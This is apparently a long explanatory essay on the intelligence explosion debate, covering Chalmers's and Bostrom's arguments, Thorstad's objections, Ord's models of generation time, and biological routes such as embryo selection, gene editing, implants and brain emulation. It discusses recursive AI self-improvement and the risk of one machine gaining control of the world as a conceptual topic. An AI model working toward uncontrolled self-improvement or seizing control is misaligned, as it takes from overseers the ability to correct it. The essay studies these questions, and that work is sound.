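Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives. People might decide not to build AI+, or might forbid it, and an AI+ machine might see that creating a more intelligent successor was not in its interest. Chalmers considered motives the most likely obstacle. But when he raised the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

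Chalmers admitted in a footnote that the distinction between a defeater and a false premise is unclear in one kind of case. Suppose a machine knows how to design its successor but cannot get enough chips to train it. If we say that the machine has the ability but circumstances prevent it from using it, the argument survives. If we say that it never had the ability, the third premise is false. Much of the later criticism concerns such obstacles, and the phrase "absent defeaters" can make the argument look safer from them than it is.

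### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited responses to Chalmers's argument and published 26, including Hutter's essay on what an intelligence explosion would look like from outside. In his reply, Chalmers counted about four authors who thought a singularity likely, about eleven who were sympathetic, three mild sceptics and seven outright sceptics. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail.

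One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each machine in the series must be more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed amount. That is a correct reading of the argument, but it doesn't explain why there should always be a next machine that meets the definition. The argument again relies on the proportionality thesis for that. Chalmers thought his argument might depend largely on that thesis, and called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on it.

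The most useful challenge came from a teacher in the audience at one of his talks. A superteacher, in this argument, is a teacher trained by us who surpasses every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

A parody of Good's argument replaces the machines with teachers, each training pupils who become better teachers still. Nobody expects an explosion of teaching ability, because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains eventually set a limit. The form of Good's argument therefore cannot guarantee an explosion, and the conclusion also depends on facts about the thing being improved. A designer can replace any part of a machine, while a teacher has to work with the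 brain the pupil already has. This is a reason to expect more room for improvement in machines, but it doesn't show that each gain would keep producing a proportionate gain in the next machine.

### Bostrom's formula

The proportionality thesis leaves out time, as Good's paragraph did. Bostrom supplied it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a formula, which Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines at length:

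rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of improving

Bostrom called the numerator optimization power, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. He called the denominator recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Defined this way, the formula is close to true by definition, and its predictions depend on how the two quantities change as the system improves.

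In Bostrom's model of an explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. The figures fit the following assumptions. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, starting at 1. Human designers contribute a constant effort of 1, and the system contributes an effort equal to *I*. The difficulty of improving it falls as 1/*I*, so a system that is twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Then

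d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)*I*

where *k* is (ln 2)/18 per month, so that the human designers on their own would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. The time needed to reach level *I* works out at 18 × log₂(2*I*/(1 + *I*)) months. For *I* = 2 this gives 7.5, for *I* = 1,000 it gives 17.97, and as *I* grows without limit it approaches 18.

Keeping everything else the same and changing only the assumption about difficulty produces very different futures:

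| Difficulty of improving, as *I* rises | First doubling | Thousandfold growth | Level after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* (Bostrom's case) | 7.5 months | 18 months, less a day | Infinite |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | 3 |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years | 2.1 |

All three systems initially improve at the same speed, and the slowest takes only about twice as long to double as the fastest. Someone with imperfect instruments might not be able to tell them apart in the first few months.

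Bostrom argued for the first row from the history of computing. He supposed that systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought was about what had happened. If so, equal effort kept producing ever larger gains, and the difficulty of improving them must have been falling. Thorstad replied that the chip industry had to increase its effort enormously to sustain the doubling, and that what doubled was hardware capacity, which is not the same as intelligence. If Thorstad is right, the historical record supports the bottom row of the table or something slower still.

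Bostrom also described ways in which improving a system might stay easy for a while. A project that had emulated one brain could simplify the emulation or copy other brains. Developers could give a system far more text, such as the whole Library of Congress, or buy it faster hardware. Thorstad accepted that all of these would help, but saw no reason to think they would keep helping for long enough. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, or that a system might suddenly improve once its general reasoning was good enough to apply to improving itself. Thorstad thought these suggestions only restated the hope of rapid improvement, without evidence. Developers have since trained language models on far more text, and the models became more capable than most people expected, but they did not suddenly become superintelligent.

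The infinity at 18 months comes from a different assumption, that the system uses every gain the instant it makes it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord dropped this assumption in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He defined "generation time" as the time it takes to get from one system to the better one it helps to make. He proved that growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and the gains add up to more than any limit. A fixed minimum generation time rules this out, however large the gains are.

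A short minimum generation time prevents a mathematical singularity but may not delay rapid improvement by much. If Bostrom's system improves through a new version every month instead of continuously, it reaches about 12 times its starting level after 18 months, instead of infinity. It passes 1,000 times its starting level in the 23rd month, about five months later than it would with continuous improvement. A one-year minimum would cause a much longer delay, so Ord recommended requiring AI developers to report their generation times.

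### What Thorstad asked for

Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, accepted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputed the growth predicted by the singularity hypothesis, which he defined as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

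He first objected that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth is common in nature and rarely lasts. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the historical population figures, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

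This objection shifts the burden of proof to those who predict an explosion, but it cannot show that an explosion will not happen. How much evidence they need depends on what exactly they claim. Thorstad considered intelligence that doubles every two years too slow for an explosion, because it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Yet twenty years is well within the "decades" that Chalmers allowed, and this growth is only exponential. The demand for extraordinary evidence therefore counts more against Bostrom's 18 months than against Chalmers's conclusion.

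Chalmers still needed to give evidence for the proportionality thesis, and he had offered very little. He remarked that even a fairly small difference in design ability can lead to a large difference in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing important. Thorstad made two good replies.

The first is that Turing is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The dispute is over whether returns stay high over dozens of generations of machines, not whether they can be high at some moment.

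The second reply is that the example shifts from intelligence to skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could instead use the version of the argument about a single skill, with design ability as the skill that grows. But Turing's computers could not design anything, and it is hard to see why the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person should count as small. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 give this reply some support, because the agent that was best at a task was not always the best at improving agents.

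Without the Turing example, the thesis is unsupported, but an explosion may not need the thesis in full. In Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the gain halves at each step and the level never rises far. If the gains shrink more slowly, to 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the step), the level can rise without limit. By Ord's theorem, it could even reach infinity at a finite date if the generation times fell fast enough. But the rise would take many more steps. The level doubles in about seven generations with a constant 10% gain, but takes more than 600 with these shrinking gains, and a thousandfold rise takes about 6 × 10²⁹. The lack of a ceiling would therefore have no noticeable effect unless each generation became almost instantaneous.

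### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The careless fish in the shallows are easy to catch, but later catches take longer because the remaining fish are warier and live deeper.

Thorstad cited evidence from several fields that research productivity falls over time. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The example closest to AI comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry put vastly more people and money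 into it. Thorstad argued that handing the research over to machines would not remove the problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make whoever does the research. He allowed that machines could help in one respect, since human researchers need longer and longer to learn what others have already discovered, and machines should find this much easier.

The point about the pond is right, but AI research has a feature that fishing lacks. If machines do the research, better software also means more researchers. Ord showed what follows with a standard equation from the economics of growth. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the number of researchers, with *k* a constant:

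d*A*/d*t* = *k* *L*ᵖ *A*¹⁻ᵇ

The exponent *p* is at most 1, and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* is above 0, and makes each further improvement harder than the last. With a fixed number of researchers, efficiency grows more slowly than an exponential. But suppose the researchers are programs running on a fixed stock of compute *C*. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many of them, so *L* = *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes

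d*A*/d*t* = *k* *C*ᵖ *A*¹⁺ᵖ⁻ᵇ

If *p* is larger than *b*, the exponent on *A* is above 1 and growth accelerates. An explosion is therefore possible even though the equation includes diminishing returns. It depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than its difficulty, which economists have tried to estimate as the quantity *r*.

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. By Thorstad's figure, research productivity fell eighteenfold over those doublings, so each one took about 14% more research than the one before. If machines did this research, and each doubling in chip capacity also doubled the number of machines at work, the workforce would grow by 100% while the difficulty grew by 14%. Assuming that twice as many researchers do twice as much, each doubling would take only about 57% as long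 as the last.

This calculation overstates the pace of progress, because factories take years to build, old chips stay in use, and twice as many researchers seldom do twice as much. Improvements to AI software may also get harder much more quickly than improvements to chips did. Still, the fall in chip productivity is compatible with an explosion, even though it looks like strong evidence against one, because diminishing returns slow the process but stop it from accelerating only if they are steep enough.

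*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), a direct reply to Thorstad and other critics, assumes that twice the effective compute supports twice as many AI researchers. A reader on the EA Forum, where Kirk-Giannini had posted the abstract, doubted the value of extra copies, because human colleagues bring new ideas and different training, while copies of one AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of Ava, a talented researcher whom a company can duplicate at will. He argued that a company hiring people has to accept less talented candidates as it grows, but every copy of Ava is as good as the first, and the copies can learn different things once they exist. The reader agreed about the first few copies but thought a whole company of Avas would share all her blind spots.

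He has some experimental support, since the Darwin Gödel Machine did much worse when it could not draw on an archive of different agents. In Ord's equation, copies that think too much alike would lower *p* but not make it zero.

### Slow steps and hard limits

If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the remaining tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast. Suppose one round of AI research takes ten weeks, nine of them spent on thinking and programming and one on an experiment that nobody can hurry. Machines that think ten times as fast would shorten the round to 1.9 weeks, and infinitely fast machines would shorten it to one week.

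Thorstad took this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues, and listed steps that might be hard to improve. Better hardware, for example, requires mines, factories, machine tools and a lot of electricity. Even one slow step could delay the whole loop, so a fast explosion requires people or machines to overcome every serious bottleneck.

A bottleneck of this kind slows improvement without limiting how far it goes. Ord pointed out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of ordinary progress every year. Ten years at that rate would bring a century's worth of progress in AI, though the growth would not be accelerating and so would not count as a singularity by Thorstad's definition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. MacAskill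 and Moorhouse expect very rapid progress even if AI never improves itself recursively and the growth of compute soon stops. Their forecast is therefore less vulnerable to Thorstad's arguments, but if it comes true, that will not be evidence for an intelligence explosion.

Bottlenecks also suggest a more realistic curve than Bostrom's, and Ord sketched one with four phases. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As machines take over the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, the system nears some ceiling and levels off. On this curve, the growth rate climbs only while there are human delays left to remove.

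Growth must eventually stop, as Thorstad's argument from physical limits shows. He noted that the transistors in the best chips were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them closer makes them overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. No serious defender of the idea disputes that growth must stop, but there is disagreement about how high intelligence can rise first. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to bring humans close to the upper limit of intelligence, which is a fair reply to anyone who puts that limit at the human level.

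Ord listed several ceilings that a self-improving system could hit before the ultimate limits: the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, gaps in the available training data, and flaws in the AI that began the process. Any of these might stop an intelligence explosion well short of what physics permits, but they might also all lie far above human ability, as the ceiling in chess did. Of Thorstad's objections, only the one about physical limits strictly rules anything out, and it rules out only endless growth.

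### Whether performance only rises in a straight line

Thorstad's last objection is that enormous increases in computing power have brought modest increases in performance. He cited a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance rose linearly. He added that the best chips had gone from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion, so if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would say they did. If intelligence rises so much more slowly than its inputs, exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in the inputs.

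The problem with this argument is that its conclusion depends on the scale used to measure chess strength. Every additional 400 points of Elo rating multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds against a fixed opponent. Ord pointed out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and that nobody has shown which of the two is the natural measure of intelligence. So we cannot determine from the chess record whether progress was linear or exponential.

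Chalmers had recognised the same difficulty in 2010, when he noted that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. He asked only for a measure that fits our ordinary judgements well enough. But we cannot tell by ordinary judgement whether a machine is twice or ten times as intelligent as Einstein, and the phrase "as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse" is vivid but gives no number.

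Part of the objection still holds when progress is measured on a different scale. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so each extra day of forecast requires many times more precision than the last. This property of the weather means that forecasts lengthen only linearly as precision grows exponentially, and a superintelligence would face the same limit. In tasks like this, an explosion in intelligence would bring only a modest gain in results.

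Thorstad invited his opponents to name another measure that had risen exponentially, and wrote that they had not yet offered a plausible one. One candidate now is the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and time horizons have grown exponentially or perhaps faster for several years. Ord warned against reading too much into this, because a system that became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test would have an infinite time horizon but might still be poor at learning new things or having original ideas.

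The most relevant quantity for an intelligence explosion is probably how much useful AI research a system gets done, since that determines how soon the next improvement arrives. Elo ratings and transistor counts do not measure this. Thorstad's fifth objection therefore does not rule out an explosion or show that one would be slow, but it does show that anyone who predicts exponential growth in "intelligence" should first say what they are measuring.

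### The weak version and Thorstad's answer

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend a strong and a weak form of the singularity hypothesis. They offer a mathematical model and some data in support of the strong form, which involves accelerating growth. But they argue that the weak form is much easier to support, survives most of the objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a philosophical talk, makes a similar distinction. It describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but presents it as credible that recursive self-improvement could change what AI systems can do, in ways that matter for safety, within a short time.

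In a podcast interview recorded in October 2025 (Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*), Thorstad called the weak version "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion. He said that until recently everybody had agreed that the hypothesis was about accelerating growth and intelligence orders of magnitude beyond our own. He suspected that people were using the word "weak" to back away from their earlier claims.

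Thorstad is right that defending a weaker claim does not support the stronger one, and Bostrom's model certainly needs the stronger one. His history is less convincing, because Good never specified a growth curve and Chalmers assumed equal proportional gains, which produce ordinary exponential growth if each generation takes the same time. Thorstad's own paper mentions that Chalmers used an exponential model. A version without acceleration has therefore been part of the philosophical debate since at least 2010.

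The difference between the versions matters most for how people could respond. Thorstad argued that if superintelligence arrives slowly, rival developers have time to catch up and everyone else has time to react, so one machine is much less likely to end up controlling the world. Ord's tenfold speed-up falls between the two cases. Progress doesn't accelerate after the initial jump, but in the five years a government might take to pass a law, AI would still make fifty years of progress at the old rate.

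## 2011 to 2026: biological routes to greater intelligence

Good's argument applies about as well to people as to machines. In *SRG 4*, an online reading group's October 2014 discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one member rewrote Good's paragraph with "person" in place of "machine". In this version, improving people is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Another member replied that even someone far more intelligent than von Neumann would not have enough time to master every field.

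Living brains already produce intelligence, and people may be able to change them. The question of whether hardware or software is the obstacle leaves out this possibility. Vinge had listed biology among his four routes but wrote little about it.

In the summer of 2011, the science fiction writer Charles Stross started an argument about the singularity by denying that AI would take off, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defended the possibility. Munkittrick (2011), in *The AI Singularity is Dead; Long Live the Cybernetic Singularity*, complained that both sides had missed "the human beings". He expected people to merge with computers gradually, through better and better connections to the brain. His main evidence was advanced chess, in which a human playing with a computer's help was stronger than either alone. He thought computers were good at calculation and people at strategy and imagination.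 That was true of the computers of his time, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seldom improves their play.

In Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the physicist Stephen Hsu argued for a genetic route to greater intelligence. He compared AI researchers to islanders who find the wreckage of wartime aircraft and assume they could soon make aluminium propellers themselves. Intelligent brains took billions of years to evolve, and he thought programmers had little idea how to find intelligent programs. Human intelligence already exists, and thousands of DNA variants each affect it slightly. Hsu estimated very roughly that having the better version of every variant would raise intelligence by 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000.

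Coin tosses show where such a number comes from. If you toss 10,000 coins, the average result is 5,000 heads, with a standard deviation (the usual spread) of 50. Ten thousand heads is therefore 100 standard deviations above average. That will never happen by chance, but a person could produce it by turning over every coin that landed tails.

The calculation assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond anything seen in a living person. Selective breeding has sometimes pushed a trait well beyond its original range. Meat chickens from 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 strain raised on the same feed, although fast-growing birds are prone to leg and heart problems. But an IQ score only ranks a person against other people, so nobody can say what a score of 1,000 would mean.

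The philosopher David Pearce put the two ideas together. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, accepted that improving each generation of children would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". He expected the explosion to come from adults who edit their own genes. They would use ordinary AI to simulate a change, make it, become more intelligent and then design a better one. (A "2026 edition" of the essay is not evidence of Pearce's current views, because a transcript published by HedWeb (2026), his website, shows that Claude wrote it on request.)

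### Whether superintelligence requires consciousness

Pearce also argued that digital computers could never be fully superintelligent, however good their hardware and software became. A brain processes colour, shape and movement in different places, yet you see a single red ball rolling past. The binding problem is the question of how the brain combines them into one experience. In Pearce's view, a digital computer cannot solve it, because it is only a collection of separate operations, with no subject to have the experience. He called such machines "zombies", and *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence* applies the word to large language models as well. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence would have to understand pain, colour and other minds from the inside, which he thought no zombie could do.

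Pearce suspected that brains solve the binding problem through quantum coherence, in which many particles share a single quantum state. He admitted that this is not a mainstream view. The physicist Max Tegmark had estimated that such a state would break down in a warm brain within 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten billion times faster than a nerve impulse. Pearce answered that the brain might run through a very rapid series of these states. He suggested that experiments could test this, but none has confirmed it.

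Even if Pearce is right about consciousness, an intelligence explosion could still happen. He listed six abilities that make up full-spectrum superintelligence. The last covers mathematics, computer science, the natural sciences and AI programming, and he agreed that faster computers improve it. Good's argument depends only on that ability, so a machine without any experiences could redesign itself until nobody understood it.

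Pearce's claim would matter more if a lack of unified experience also limited what a machine can do. He pointed to patients with brain damage who can't see movement, or can't see more than one object at a time. These cases show that failing to combine information is disabling, but not that combining it requires experience. A driverless car merges camera images and distance measurements into one map and steers by it, whether or not it experiences anything. Language models can also answer many questions about what people believe and feel. Pearce wrote that his argument for the superiority of biological minds "isn't decisive".

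### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic route parents can already buy. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. It can then take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many DNA variants on a trait. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain is the average lead of the best of *n* random draws, multiplied by the spread of predicted scores among siblings. For ten embryos and a score that explains 16% of the variation in IQ, the calculation runs as follows:

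1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points.
2. A score that explains 16% of the variance has a correlation of √0.16, or 0.4, with IQ. Its predictions therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × 0.4, or 6 points, in the whole population.
3. Only about half of the genetic variance occurs between siblings. The standard deviation among embryos from one couple is therefore 6 ÷ √2, or about 4.2 points.
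4. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 4.2 is about 6.5 points.

In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had estimated a larger gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings, as *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains. That spread requires a score that explains half the variation in IQ, and nobody has one. Even so, they expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

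Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with the scores of the time in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They took DNA data from 919 young Greek men, paired them at random and simulated the embryos each pair might produce. Their score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points. With five embryos, a more typical number for one round of IVF, the gain was about 2.5 points.

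An average gain is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues calculated that even with a score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ, the highest-scoring of ten embryos from average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, give or take 19. The child would still have about a one-in-four chance of a below-average IQ. They also looked at 28 families, most of them large, whose children had grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven of them. That is only a little better than the three or four expected from choosing at random.

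### What the 16% score can deliver

*Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports the 16% figure (16.4% before rounding) for unrelated people. Some of a score's predictive power among unrelated people doesn't come from the child's own genes, since parents with certain variants may also raise their children differently. Comparing siblings removes most of this effect because they share the same parents.

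Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, the effect of the score was 0.355 standard deviations of test performance for each standard deviation of the score, down from 0.406. That lowers the expected gain from ten embryos to 5.8 points. But the test had only 13 questions and measured intelligence imprecisely. After a standard correction for this, the combined estimate from two groups of siblings rises to 0.448, which gives about 7.3 points. The original estimate of 6.5 points is therefore reasonable, although both corrections are uncertain.

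| Embryos | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | Gain with Shulman and Bostrom's assumed spread | Gain with the new score, measured between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 9.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 12.2 points |

Going from ten embryos to a thousand only doubles the gain, so better scores would help more than extra embryos. Real gains would also be smaller than the table shows, because many embryos never lead to a birth, so parents may have to use their second or third choice. The score also works less well for some families. It kept only 64% of its correlation with ability among African American children, because most of its data came from people of European ancestry.

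Herasight, which built the score, has not published the full method because it sells the product, so outsiders can't reproduce the 16.4%. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) puts the best previous scores at up to 11% among unrelated people and reports a larger drop between siblings than Herasight found.

Before the new score came out, The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argued that scores of this type could never explain more than about 14% of the variance within families, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to around 6 points. The new score is roughly at that ceiling before the correction for the short test. The Infinitesimal also pointed out that when a person takes the same IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the results differ by 8 points on average.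 This comparison understates the importance of the gain, because test errors are as likely to be up as down and average out over a large group, while a real gain would remain.

The Infinitesimal's other objection is harder to answer. In one large study, variants linked to higher intelligence in children who inherited them tended to be linked to lower intelligence in children whose parents carried them but didn't pass them on. Nobody has explained this well. It probably reflects a distortion in the data, but it shows that researchers understand little about what the scores measure.

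Several American companies sell polygenic selection of embryos. *How to Make Superbabies* describes a service from Heliospect that could add about 3 to 7 IQ points. Other companies emphasise health. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Herasight estimates that most customers gain one to four years of healthy life. The United States has no federal law against the practice, but British clinics are not allowed to offer it. In late 2025, some British couples were getting round the rule by requesting their embryos' raw data and sending it to American companies. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, still considered the practice experimental because most of the evidence came from models, not children.

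### Many generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger gains from iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each cycle might take six months or less, because the embryos would not have to grow into adults before reproducing. The bioethicist Sparrow (2013) called the same process "in vitro eugenics" and thought it could be used to study inherited diseases.

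With the new score, ten cycles of 5.8 points would add 58 points in five years if nothing went wrong. About one person in 18,000 has an IQ of 158 or higher, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of living people. With the ideal score in Shulman and Bostrom's calculation, ten cycles would add 115 points, which is so far above average that you would not expect anyone who has ever lived to have reached it.

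Both totals are too high. Each cycle uses up some of the variation that selection depends on. Most scores also rely on markers near the important variants, and their link to those variants weakens as DNA is reshuffled each generation. Avoiding dangerous inbreeding would require many donors, but the final child would then be only distantly related to the couple raising it.

No laboratory can yet complete even one full cycle in humans. Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan produced healthy mice from laboratory-grown eggs by 2016, but human eggs have proved much harder to make. In September 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon reported putting nuclei from human skin cells into donated eggs and making the eggs discard half of the chromosomes. About 9% of the 82 resulting eggs developed for six days after fertilisation, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up a donated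 egg for every new one, which would make repeated selection difficult.

### Editing genes

Selection is limited to the variants that the parents have, while editing can introduce others. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. He had tried to make twin girls resistant to HIV, but the edits did not match the natural protective variant. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

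Editing for intelligence would be much more difficult because it involves many variants that each have a small effect. Each copy of the strongest common variants that researchers had linked to intelligence by 2014 was associated with about 0.3 of an IQ point. Fifty edits of that size would add 15 points. If each edit had a 95% chance of working as intended, the chance that all fifty would work would be about 8%. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause the difference, whereas selection can use a variant that tends to be inherited along with the one that does.

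A survey published in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has prevented the drug regulator from considering trials of the procedure since 2015. Investors still became interested, and two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans in 2025 to study embryo editing, which they presented as a way to prevent disease. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

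Pearce's adults would edit their own genes, so they would not need to wait for children to grow up. Doctors have made progress with gene editing in living patients. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed for his mutation and prepared in only about six months. But the editor had to reach his liver, which is a far easier target than billions of brain cells. Many of the variants that affect intelligence probably have much of their effect before birth, so changing them in an adult may be too late.

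There may also be side effects. Pearce cited mice with extra copies of the NR2B gene, which learned faster but were more sensitive to pain. He imagined a person correcting this by editing another gene, and using software to manage the growing number of interactions.

The loop Pearce described also needs a way to tell which edits work. He admitted that proper trials would take decades and that ethics committees would reject most of them, so he expected people to experiment on themselves. But if repeat IQ tests differ by 8 points on average, a person could not detect a 3-point gain from an edit with one test. People editing their own brains have no test comparable to those used by the self-improving programs of 2025 and 2026, which could test every change on dozens of tasks within hours.

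### Brain implants

Brain implants avoid most of the genetics. Stephen Hawking had suggested that people should use genetic engineering and brain–computer links to keep up with machines. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) rejected genetic engineering but welcomed the links. He imagined tiny robots in the brain that would communicate wirelessly with its neurons and add trillions of connections. No such robots exist, and the implants that doctors can now fit have at most a few thousand electrodes.

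These devices help people who have lost an ability. By September 2025, twelve people with severe paralysis had received an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, and could control computers with it. In 2023, a team at Stanford enabled a woman who could no longer speak clearly to communicate at 62 words a minute. That is less than half the speed of ordinary conversation, so a healthy person would gain nothing from the device.

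*SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's reasons for doubting that implants would lead to superintelligence. Surgery is risky, and healthy people already have eyes and hands that move information in and out very well. One person could not simply download another's knowledge, because every brain stores concepts in its own way. A faster connection would also help only if the brain could process what arrived. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech gave this last point some support in 2024, when they estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in around a billion.

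A better implant might do part of the thinking itself. But then most of the improvement would come from the computer, and it is not clear why the computer would have to be inside the head. Kurzweil expected links to the brain to keep people level with AI for only a couple of decades, after which the biological part of a combined mind would become trivial.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means copying a brain onto a computer, rather than adding a machine to the brain. Evolution and the person's own experience supply the software, so engineers don't have to work out how to write a mind. They need a sufficiently detailed scan, a good model of how each type of cell behaves and a computer fast enough to run the result.

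In October 2024, an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has more than half a million times as many neurons. The same year, researchers from Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, and the images took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, images of a whole human brain would take up well over a billion terabytes.

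As part of their case for a complexity brake, Allen and Greaves had argued that a wiring diagram would not be enough. Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* supports this. Biologists have had a map of its only 302 neurons since 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. Philip Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fruit fly. They built a simple computer model from the fly's wiring diagram and the type of signal each neuron probably sends, and experiments on living flies confirmed its predictions about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. A wiring diagram therefore contains more usable information than Allen and Greaves expected, although predicting a reflex is much easier than reproducing a mind that learns.

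If Pearce is right about quantum coherence, an emulation on an ordinary computer would not be conscious and might not behave like the original. If he is wrong, emulation would make biological improvement much faster. Programmers could copy an emulated scientist, run her faster, or test a small change to her brain and undo it. Emulation would give a person these advantages of software without requiring a new theory of intelligence.

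### How long one round takes

These methods form a loop only if the enhanced minds improve the method that produced them. Kurzweil objected to Hawking that doing this through births would be "absurdly slow". He wrote that machines beyond the human level would already be arriving by the time the first engineered generation grew up. A child born when he wrote that, in 2001, turned 25 in 2026, the year Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

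| Route | Rough time for one round | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection or editing | 20 to 30 years | A child has to grow up and train as a researcher |
| Iterated embryo selection | Six months a cycle, then 20 to 30 years | The same |
| Gene editing in adults | Years, or decades with proper trials | Waiting for effects and side effects |
| Brain implants | Years | Developing the device, surgery and trials |
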